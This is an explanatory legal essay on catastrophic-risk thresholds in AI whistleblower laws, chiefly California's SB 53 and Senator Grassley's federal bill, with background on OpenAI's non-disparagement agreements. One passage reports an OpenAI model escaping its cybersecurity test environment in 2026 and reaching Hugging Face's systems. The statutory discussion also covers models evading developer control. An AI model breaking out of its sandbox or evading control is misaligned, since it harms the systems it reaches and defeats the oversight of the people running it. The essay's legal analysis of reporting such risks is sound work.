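# Catastrophic-Risk Thresholds in AI Whistleblower Protection Laws

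## Why warnings about AI risk fell outside whistleblower law

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers from punishing workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. In the United States, most of these laws protect workers who report illegal conduct to someone in authority. They suit artificial intelligence poorly because some of the people who build AI systems have wanted to warn about dangers that no law yet forbids. California responded in September 2025 with SB 53, which protects some AI employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if they cannot point to a broken law. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would also cover less serious dangers, and some advocates want no minimum severity.

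### What a whistleblower law does

Whistleblower statutes vary, but each must specify who may report, what they may report and to whom, how sure they need to be, and what they can claim if their employer retaliates. Retaliation means punishing a worker for reporting, whether by dismissal, demotion or other harm. A report that meets all of a statute's conditions is called a protected disclosure. Someone who tells the truth to the wrong recipient, or about the wrong sort of problem, can lose her job and have no claim.

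Whistleblower laws usually protect reports made to government agencies or to people inside the company with the authority to fix the problem, and may not cover a report to a newspaper. A worker who suffers retaliation can typically sue the employer or file a complaint with an agency, and ask for money or her old job back, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank.

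Whistleblower laws usually require a reasonable belief, meaning that the worker had reasonable grounds for her report even if it proves wrong. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, the belief must be reasonable in the circumstances, and the worker's motive matters only where it bears on her credibility, according to the *Whistleblower Protection Act Fact Sheet* (2024). A federal engineer therefore does not lose protection for reporting out of spite.

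The most important distinction for AI is between a violation rule, which protects reports of suspected breaches of law, and a danger rule, which protects reports of a danger even if no law has been broken. Railroad workers have both protections. A violation rule protects a track inspector who reports that her employer is ignoring a federal safety regulation. If she reports track that looks unsafe although no regulation covers the defect, she is protected by a danger rule in federal law that covers railroad workers who report "hazardous safety or security conditions" (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025).

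When a worker reports a danger rather than a breach of law, there is no statute to show that a legislature has already decided the conduct matters. Almost any technology is dangerous to somebody, so lawmakers who want to protect these reports need a way to decide which dangers count. They can add a severity threshold, which is the amount or kind of harm that a danger must threaten before the rule applies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act* quotes the statutory threshold for federal employees as "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety," which does not specify a number of deaths or a sum of money.

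### Why AI workers had only violation rules

That federal danger rule does not protect employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) explains that the act covers most federal civil service employees, and no equivalent law covers the whole private sector. Congress has instead legislated industry by industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law* counted at least 18 industry-specific statutes. Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill* reports advocates' complaint that AI workers lack specific protections like those for workers in nuclear and airline safety.

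Warnings about AI risk fell outside whistleblower law partly because AI has had no disaster comparable to those that preceded the financial industry's whistleblower laws. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) observe in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 crisis. One federal statute, the Occupational Safety and Health Act, applies to employers generally, but it protects complaints about safety at work, and a model that could help someone outside the company attack a power grid is not a workplace hazard in that sense.

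Protection therefore depends mostly on state law, especially California's, because most companies that develop frontier models have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code is a strong whistleblower statute. As reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code* (2026), it protects employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that their information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. They may report it to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. An employer who retaliates owes damages and a civil penalty of $10,000, and since 2020 successful plaintiffs can also recover their attorney fees, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022).

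These protections all depend on a violation. California does recognise one narrow kind of report about danger. A workplace notice in CSU Dominguez Hills' *Whistleblower Protection Act* lists unsafe working conditions alongside breaches of law, but only "with reference to employee safety or health", and it does not list danger to the public.

Some other states protect more warnings. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the one exception to the general pattern of protecting only reports of violations. That seems to be a mistake, since the Institute for Law & AI describes an Illinois statute that protects any employee with a good faith belief that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Neither law does much for staff in San Francisco. Judges in many states have also barred dismissals that violate a clearly established public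 policy, and a court might well apply that doctrine to an AI safety warning. But a worker deciding whether to speak can't count on it, because so much depends on how a particular court reads the facts.

Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap with a hypothetical. A company trains a new model, and a routine internal evaluation finds that users can, with some effort, get it to plan and execute cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, misdescribes the test results in public, and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold conclude that the company may have broken a law. American criminal law is broad, and after a disaster an inventive prosecutor might win a conviction. But an employee who takes the test results to a government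 agency before any disaster has to risk her job on the chance that the company broke a law.

Something close to this hypothetical has since happened. In 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk coming and told the government. SB 53 had been enacted by then, but its danger rule applies only to catastrophic risks.

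Trade secret law and contract law make the problem worse. Trade secret law punishes people who disclose a company's valuable secrets, and test results may well count as secrets. Since 2016 a federal statute has given immunity to people who pass trade secrets to the government in confidence, but "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law." Like section 1102.5, it therefore doesn't cover warnings about dangers that don't involve a suspected violation. Under contract law, American courts generally let adults sign away their freedom to talk about an employer. Judges sometimes refuse to enforce a nondisclosure agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that the agreement can still frighten people into silence.

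### The OpenAI agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing staff. Willison (2024) reproduces the main passage. The agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all of their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Piper thought it was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

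Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, declined to sign. He had quit by 18 April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI," as quoted in *OpenAI Exodus*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the industry's term for a system that can do anything a human can.) In simeon_c's forum thread proposing to compensate him, Kokotajlo put the equity at about 85% of his family's net worth; TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts it at roughly $2 million. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company but did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it. Even after refusing, he could not say everything, because he was still under the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he was hired.

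He seems not to have lost the money. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units," whether or not they had signed. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. According to Gizmodo, Vox then obtained documents that made equity conditional in this way and were signed by Altman and other senior executives. In a statement printed by Quartz, OpenAI promised to remove the clauses from its standard paperwork and to release former staff from them, except where the non-disparagement promise was mutual. Press coverage had forced the change, and the law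 stayed as it was. Bullock and Arnold point out that any other AI company could still write similar terms.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The signatories said ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they "focus on illegal activity," while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, to set up an anonymous channel for reporting concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies to promise not to retaliate against people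 who make confidential information public after other processes have failed.

The letter and its anonymous signatures are good evidence that people inside these companies feared retaliation. The letter is weaker evidence that retaliation had prevented anyone from disclosing a particular danger, because the signatories described no specific system, test or incident. Confidentiality obligations may explain this omission for at least some of them. William Saunders, another signatory from OpenAI, was more specific when he testified to the Senate that September. Saunders (2024) said that for long periods, security vulnerabilities at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He had resigned because he "lost faith" that the company would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself.

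A danger rule would also not have solved all of Kokotajlo's problem. He wanted to be free to criticise his former employer in public, and a statute that protects reports to the government does not protect public criticism. The exit agreements and the missing danger rule were separate obstacles, so a worker who overcame one could still face the other.

Some OpenAI employees did find a legal route that summer, by alleging that the company had broken an existing rule. In a letter of 1 July to the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, lawyers for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes the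 letter and the formal complaint that came before it. These rules covered the gagging of employees, but under securities law, the whistleblowers had no comparable way to report that a model was dangerous.

The complaint led Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following year, to write to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had rewritten its agreements and how many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. He also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI's safety team had sped through testing of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. Employees told the Post that the company had "squeezed" its safety protocols.

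### Safety frameworks and pause thresholds

Rushing safety testing was not obviously illegal, because the testing was mostly something AI companies had promised to do rather than a legal requirement. Companies set out many of these promises in safety frameworks, published documents that describe how a developer assesses and limits severe risks. Frameworks tend to address very large harms. OpenAI's description of "catastrophic risks," which Grassley took from the Post, covered incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the severe harm or death of many people. A framework may also contain a pause threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the developer has said that training or release should stop until safeguards are in place. Section 1102.5 protects employees who report violations of the law, but an employee who reported in 2024 that her company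 had continued past its own threshold would have been reporting a broken promise. SB 53 has partly changed this. Large frontier developers must now publish a framework and comply with it, so any employee may report a failure to comply as a violation, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. Critics also propose their own pause thresholds, which are often stricter, but this rule does not cover those that no developer has adopted.

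### Three positions on severity

People who want a danger rule for AI disagree about where to set the severity threshold, or whether to have one. The danger rule in California's SB 53 has a catastrophic threshold, requiring a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. Grassley's bill uses a lower threshold with no figure, the "substantial and specific danger" standard from federal employment law. Sayidali and colleagues think this standard suits AI better because the risks are so uncertain.

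Other advocates have asked for protection that does not depend on severity. The "Right to Warn" signatories wrote of "risk-related concerns", which ranged from entrenched inequality to human extinction, but they were asking for commitments from companies rather than legislation. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a legislative proposal, would stop employers from blocking disclosures to the government about anything that is illegal, poses a significant risk to public welfare, or violates the company's public commitments. It sets no severity threshold for violations of public commitments.

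Bullock and Arnold's employee, with her alarming cyberattack results, would fare differently under each approach. Damage of tens of millions of dollars is far below SB 53's threshold, so to use its danger rule she would at least have to show that crippled infrastructure could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Under Grassley's wording, the evaluators' findings alone might well be enough. If the law protected reports of broken public commitments, she would only have to show that the company had promised safeguards it did not deliver, regardless of the size of the danger.

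## The case for a catastrophic threshold in California's SB 53

Two sections of the California Labor Code determine whether SB 53 would protect the employee with the alarming cyberattack results. Section 1107.1 contains the danger rule, and section 1107 defines its terms. Both took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Legislature's *California § 1107* (2025). Supporters of SB 53 defended the law as a whole far more often than its severity threshold, so the best case for the threshold has to draw on the text and its history as well as their statements.

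### What a protected report must show

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a covered employee who reports that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk." A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but she can report a danger before it harms anybody. The same section protects her if she reports a breach of SB 53's transparency duties.

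Under SB 53, a report about danger has to pass two tests. First, the danger must be "specific and substantial", a phrase that reverses the order of two words in the federal standard and probably means much the same thing. That test alone could cover a danger to ten people. Second, the danger must result from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines using thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion.

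Together the tests may exclude purely financial harm. Suppose a model acting alone could steal $2 billion from bank accounts. The theft would be a catastrophic risk because, under section 1107, a large enough property loss qualifies even without casualties. But the employee must also show a danger to public health or safety, and stolen money might not be one. A court might find that it is, since SB 53 must be construed liberally. On a literal reading, though, she can rely on the billion-dollar threshold only if the property damage also endangers people, as an attack on a power grid might.

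### The elements of a catastrophic risk

Section 1107 requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material," but the Legislature defined neither word. "Foreseeable" presumably excludes dangers nobody could have anticipated, which employees would be unlikely to report anyway. "Material" presumably excludes remote risks, but the statute does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as material. It is therefore unclear whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people would qualify, even though it amounts to 1,000 expected deaths.

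The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a foundation model, which is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. Even an unreleased model can create a catastrophic risk, for example through use by the company's own staff or because its weights (the numbers that training produces) are stored on a poorly guarded server.

Those activities must also "materially contribute" to the harm, so the model need not be the only cause. If a model taught terrorists to make a nerve agent, and they then made and released it, the developer could still have contributed materially to the deaths.

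The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in lost or damaged property. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would be enough. A fall in a company's share price does not count, because section 1107.2 excludes the loss of value of equity. An investigation of SB 53 by the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, describes this exclusion as a limit on what a whistleblower could sue to recover. That seems to be a misreading, because the exclusion limits what counts as property damage, which is separate from a whistleblower's own losses.

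All of this harm must arise from a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of deaths, but through separate channels and at different times. An employee might not be able to report that as a catastrophic risk. Similarly, if a model stole $10 million from each of 200 companies over a year, the total would be $2 billion, but a court would have to decide whether the thefts were a single incident.

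The incident must also involve the model doing something on a short list:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

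The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the list excludes any cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs the model to commit, whatever its scale. That is probably right for an attack that a person supervises throughout. But under the wording, coverage depends on oversight rather than on who gave the order, so a court might include an attack that somebody started with one instruction and then left running. The list might or might not cover Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical model, which helps its users attack critical infrastructure.

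The list also leaves out accidents. If a model running a power grid made an ordinary error that killed 200 people, it would not have built a weapon or evaded anyone's control, and the error would be hard to classify as murder or theft. An employee who saw that accident coming would probably need another law to protect her.

Finally, section 1107 excludes three sources of risk. One is harm caused by a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. This mostly repeats a requirement already in the definition. Another is information that a model outputs, if it is already available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could answer a biosecurity researcher's report by pointing to a textbook, and she would then have to explain what the model added.

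The other exclusion is for the "lawful activity of the federal government." The Public Press connects it to the partnerships that the Department of Defense announced in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body, which is a further obstacle for an employee worried about a military system. She might still argue that the risk came from her employer's carelessness in building the system rather than from the government's use of it.

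### Two definitions in one law

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk twice, in the Labor Code for whistleblowing and in the Business and Professions Code for the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The definitions are nearly identical, but the Labor Code's applies to any foundation model, while the other applies only to frontier models, meaning foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore use the danger rule to report concerns about one of its smaller general-purpose models, even though the company has no transparency duties for that model.

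It is unclear whether legislators intended this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists "excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold" among recent amendments. Drafters made that change in the Business and Professions Code but left the old term in the Labor Code. The committee's summary gives only the frontier-model definition, which suggests that the difference may have been an oversight. The difference still helps employees, and a court would have to start from the enacted text.

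The Business and Professions Code also defines property as "tangible or intangible property," but only for its own chapter. The Labor Code borrows that chapter's definitions of "foundation model" and "frontier developer" but not its definition of property. An employer could therefore argue that stolen data is not property under the danger rule. The argument looks weak because nothing suggests that legislators wanted a narrower meaning for whistleblowers, but an employee's lawyer would have to answer it.

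The codes also define critical safety incidents differently. The Labor Code includes theft of or tampering with model weights that causes only property damage, while the Business and Professions Code requires death or bodily injury. This difference affects who counts as a covered employee, but not which dangers an employee may report.

### From SB 1047 to the enacted text

The severity threshold predates SB 53. Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who wrote the law, had tried to regulate frontier models a year earlier with SB 1047, which would have required developers to take safety precautions and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. According to the National Law Review, its whistleblower section would have protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that their employer was breaking the bill's rules or that a model posed an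 "unreasonable risk." The release ban in the California Legislature's *SB 1047* shows that its drafters had in mind an unreasonable risk that a model will "cause or materially enable a critical harm." The Public Press summarises the whistleblower rule as covering "any risk of serious harm," which probably overstates its scope.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after 165 industry-side opponents, by the Public Press's count, had lobbied against it. His main objections were that the bill covered models because of their size and cost, regardless of their use, and that it was not based on evidence. In the passages the Assembly committee quotes, he did not criticise the whistleblower section, and he agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action."

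Newsom then appointed a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which reported in June 2025. The group observed that releasing a model in breach of a company's safety policy might be risky without being illegal. It suggested that whistleblower protections could extend beyond illegal conduct, writing that policymakers "may consider protections that cover a broader range of" activities, and mentioned "good faith" reporting of cybersecurity risks as a template. The passage on whistleblowers contains no minimum number of casualties.

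SB 53 already had a catastrophic threshold by 27 March 2025, when an early print of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protected reports of a "critical risk" to more than 100 people or of over $1 billion in damage. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysed a revised draft that used the term "catastrophic risk" instead. The definition changed again before the final votes in September.

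| Element | Draft of 27 March 2025 | Draft of 8 July 2025 | Enacted Labor Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial damage | Over $1 billion, to rights in money or property | Over $1 billion, to rights in money or property | Over $1 billion, to property, not counting lost equity value |
| Causal link | Will "result in" the harm | Will "materially contribute to" the harm | Will "materially contribute to" the harm |
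| Grouping of harms | No limit | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Any | Conducting or assisting in one | Only with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Other crimes by the model | Penal Code offences requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |
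| Exclusions | None | None | Public information, lawful federal activity, certain harms involving other software |
| Separate danger test | None | None | "Specific and substantial danger" |

Some of these changes widened protection. "Materially contribute to" covers more cases than "result in," and lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 50 makes more dangers reportable. The lower figure was in the bill by 2 September, the date of a staff briefing for the Assembly floor (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025).

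Most of the other changes narrowed the rule. A model that drained thousands of accounts in one long fraud would have fit the July draft's phrase "scheme, or course of conduct," but may not fit the enacted phrase "single incident." The July draft also covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack." Bullock and Arnold's model would have easily met that description, although the financial damage would still have been too small. The enacted version requires an attack without meaningful human oversight, which excludes much of hackers' ordinary misuse of AI. Under the March and July drafts, an employee had to report only that the company's activities posed the defined risk, and did not also have to show a specific and substantial danger.

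Much of the narrowing came late. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at the start of its September hearing that the bill had changed substantially on the Assembly floor since July (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The Public Press found that between 2 and 5 September, legislators changed dozens of lines and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Assembly staff called the bill "light-touch" in their briefing on the 2 September text and "extremely light-touch" in their briefing on the 5 September text (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025).

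The committee's September analysis attributes a list of changes to "opposition concerns," including the exclusions for public information, federal activity and equity losses, and a general "narrowing and refining" of definitions. The list does not separately mention the single-incident wording or the added danger test, but opponents may have asked for those as well.

It is less clear which opponents asked for which words. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and a spokesperson for his office declined to name the people and organisations involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but withheld any direct communications with Wiener or his staff. His staff confirmed that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance." Neither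 fact shows that TechNet or Anthropic wrote a particular clause.

Some early supporters were unhappy with the result. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, said lawmakers had "winnowed down" the protections to certain people and certain kinds of catastrophic threat. She also told the Public Press that an employee would need a "crystal ball" and would have to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The second complaint overstates the burden, because an employee only needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

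The Public Press makes a larger error of the same kind. It reports that SB 53 protects employees only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe, and its table marks warnings before harm as "not protected." The confusion seems to come from the definition of a critical safety incident, since three of the four kinds require actual harm. But that definition helps decide which employees the danger rule covers. Those employees may report a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, and a risk is by definition something that has not happened yet. When the Public Press asked Wiener whether the law protected reports made before harm occurs, he said he thought it would be "before or after," which is correct under the law's text.

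### The arguments for a high threshold

Wiener's main claim for the danger rule is that it protects reports about more than illegal conduct. He told the Public Press that this was "the first time that I'm aware of" that a law had protected reports about "a safety practice that may not violate the law." *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, similarly calls the rights the law gives select employees "unprecedented." The claim that SB 53 was first is too strong even for California. The state already had a rule on unsafe working conditions and, as the Public Press points out, a health care law that protects workers and patients who report unsafe care, whether or not it is illegal. It would be safer to say that SB 53 was California's first danger rule for AI, and that it covers harm to the general public.

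Protecting employees who report dangers that break no law is a real achievement, but it is mainly an argument for having a danger rule. A rule with a threshold of five deaths would also cover such dangers. Wiener's point supports the catastrophic threshold only if California could not have passed a lower one.

There is some evidence that the threshold made SB 53 easier to pass. Newsom had vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047, and Wiener presented the new bill to the committee as balanced and "light touch." The Senate's final floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), records that the Assembly passed it 45 to 7, and Newsom signed it. Even after the September amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the whistleblower section. In a joint letter that the committee reprints, they argued that existing whistleblower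 laws are "intentionally tied to actions that are illegal," so that everyone knows what they cover. Groups that objected to a danger rule with a threshold of 50 casualties would surely have objected more strongly to one without it.

However, the broader July draft had met little resistance in the Legislature. The Assembly's judiciary committee had passed the bill 12–0 and its privacy committee 10–0. Newsom's published reasons for the earlier veto concerned other parts of SB 1047. The March and July drafts both required more than 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so nobody tested a lower threshold. The threshold may well have been necessary for the bill to pass, but no supporter appears to have said so publicly.

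The Assembly committee made the best-developed argument for the definition, which was based on what is new about AI. The working group had advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk," the risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The committee used this advice to justify the definition's list of model behaviors. It reasoned that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could combine that information and guide the user through making a pathogen. Similarly, a large cyberattack once required a skilled computer scientist, but a model might now write the malware and find the vulnerabilities by itself.

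This is a good reason to leave some harms to other laws. It explains why SB 53 excludes information that is already public, and why the list contains weapons assistance and loss of control. It does much less to justify the numerical thresholds. If a model gives a novice the skill to build a chemical weapon that would kill 20 people, the added risk is as new as it would be if the weapon would kill 60. The committee's reasoning supports limiting the kinds of danger covered, which a legislature could do with a much lower numerical threshold.

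A related argument is that a high threshold suits a law about catastrophe. The Legislature's findings refer to "catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions," and developers must assess catastrophic risk in their safety frameworks. Staff who do that work will already know the term, so using it in the whistleblower rule is convenient. Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, and its allies came close to making this argument when they described the framework requirement as a way to manage "the most severe risks" and the whistleblower section as a way to report evidence of catastrophic risks. They did not argue that employees should be unable to report smaller risks.

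The bill's history also weakens this argument as an explanation. In March, SB 53 contained a plan for a public computing cluster and a set of whistleblower protections. Wiener had already put the threshold of 100 casualties or $1 billion in the whistleblower rule, although the bill did not yet include a duty to publish a safety framework that the threshold could match.

Trade secrets come up more often in the companies' own case. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another of the bill's sponsors, told the Public Press that if too many people had access to the protections, more of them might "take advantage of this in an unfair way to the companies." He said Encode had tried to balance public safety against the developers' concern for their trade secrets and their fear that whistleblowers would drag them into disputes. Gandhi was explaining why the law covers fewer people. A severity threshold could serve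 the same purpose by limiting what those people may disclose, but neither he nor, it seems, any other supporter made that argument.

SB 53 already protects trade secrets in ways that don't depend on the catastrophic threshold. Its whistleblower protection for reports of danger covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to the press. Covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and state officials must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets before passing a report to another part of government. A lower threshold would increase the number of confidential reports, which carries some risk of leaks, but it would not entitle anyone to publish a company's secrets.

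Supporters might also argue that a high threshold filters out weak reports, though none seems to have done so. The Institute for Law & AI makes a similar point about SB 53's limit on who may report a catastrophic risk, since the staff responsible for safety incidents are likely to be well informed, but it does not extend the point to the casualty figure. A threshold could plausibly save investigators time by excluding minor complaints. But it sorts reports by the size of the alleged harm, so a badly supported claim about a pandemic would pass more easily than careful test results showing a danger to 30 people. The requirement of reasonable cause is a better defence against weak reports because it concerns the evidence.

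The trade groups wanted more certainty than SB 53 gave them. Their joint letter called for a "brightline threshold" and warned that people in research and development may disagree about "what actions constitute risk." It called the terms of the danger rule "inherently subjective," even though a casualty figure looks like the sort of line the groups wanted. Chamber of Progress, another industry association, complained in a letter quoted in the floor briefings that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and lacked "clear and objective thresholds." Part of that letter seems to concern an older draft, since it also attacks a $100 million test for computing costs that the July draft no longer contained. Still, the industry's dissatisfaction weakens the argument that exact figures provide certainty, as does the fact that employees have to apply them to a forecast.

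Anthropic was the only frontier developer to register support for the bill with the Assembly committee. In its letter, the company welcomed "clear whistleblower protections" covering both breaches of the law and "substantial dangers to public health/safety from catastrophic risk." It also praised SB 53 for formalising practices that leading companies already followed and for sparing smaller companies unnecessary burdens. This amounts to endorsing the threshold as part of a package, and Anthropic did not explain in the letter why employees should be able to report a danger to 51 people but not to 40.

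Nobody else seems to have explained the numbers either. Wiener's statements to the committee describe the protections without defending the numbers, and the working group did not propose any for whistleblowers. The cut from 100 casualties to 50 is particularly puzzling, because it widened the law when most other amendments were narrowing it. The committee's September analysis uses the new figure without explaining the change.

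## The case for a lower danger threshold in the federal bills

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025 with Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and four other senators from both parties. The bill applies well beyond the frontier developers that SB 53 regulates. It defines artificial intelligence to include almost any machine-learning system, except common products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, and it defines employers to include nearly any business that pays someone to work. A hospital that relies on a diagnostic model would therefore owe its staff the same protection that OpenAI would owe its own.

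### What an employee could report

The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" and of an "AI violation." A security vulnerability is a failure or lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means. This part of the bill has no severity threshold. William Saunders told the Senate that hundreds of people at OpenAI could once have copied a leading model. An engineer who reported a lapse like that would not have to predict what a thief might do with the model to be protected.

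An AI violation can be either a breach of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI "may pose to public safety, public health, or national security." Neither SB 53's rule on reporting dangers nor the one for federal employees includes national security. Including it could help an employee who finds that a model gives useful assistance to a hostile military but who cannot say who would get hurt.

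The employee must reasonably believe that what she reports fits one of these definitions. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, describes the requirement as acting in good faith, but reasonable belief is stricter, since an honest employee with no grounds for her fears would not meet it. The bill also requires the danger to be both substantial and specific, though summaries tend to omit one of the two words. The Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) refers to "substantial dangers," and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) at one point refers to "a specific danger."

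### The burden of showing a failure to respond

SB 53 protects employees who report a danger. To be protected under Grassley's bill, they must report that someone failed to deal with the danger, so they need reasonable grounds to believe both that it exists and that the response was inadequate.

In many cases the extra requirement would make little difference. A company that knows its safeguards don't work and releases the model anyway has fairly obviously failed to respond. But the requirement could leave first warnings unprotected. Suppose a tester discovers on Monday that a model will guide users through sabotaging a water treatment plant, and she tells her manager that afternoon, before anyone has had time to respond. If the manager fires her on Tuesday, the company could argue that she reported a danger but not a failure to respond to it.

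A court might well reject that argument. The bill uses the broad word "regarding" to describe the link between protected information and an AI violation, and it would make little sense to protect reports to supervisors only after the supervisors had done something wrong. Still, the drafters could have removed the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

A researcher who sends an alarming result to her managers may also not hear whether they ignored it or delayed the release. She could still have a reasonable belief based on what she knew, but the company's lawyers would ask why she didn't find out more.

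The bill does not define "appropriately." An employee could compare the company's response with its published safety framework, competitors' practices, or her own professional judgement. A breach of the framework would probably be her best evidence. Luskin wants Congress to go further and count any failure to follow internal safety protocols as an AI violation. She argues that this would have protected employees who complained about OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4o. Under the current text, those employees would have to connect the rushed testing to a particular danger.

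The wording favors employees in one respect, because it covers "any" failure to respond without specifying whose. A worker at a cloud computing company could arguably report that a customer was mishandling a dangerous model. SB 53's danger rule covers only the frontier developer's own activities.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill, which they conclude "already meets most of what strong AI whistleblower legislation requires," but they propose five categories of amendment in *AWPA Suggested Amendments*. The first is material scope, meaning what an employee may report.

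### How courts read "substantial and specific danger"

Courts interpreting Grassley's bill would probably start with cases about federal employees, because the bill reuses a phrase judges have already interpreted. Much of that case law comes from litigation over the dismissal of Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police.

In late 2003, Chambers told a Washington Post reporter and a congressional staffer that her force did not have enough money or officers and that this put the public at risk. The Interior Department placed her on leave three days after the Post published its article and dismissed her the following July on six charges, several based on these conversations. She argued that she had disclosed a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

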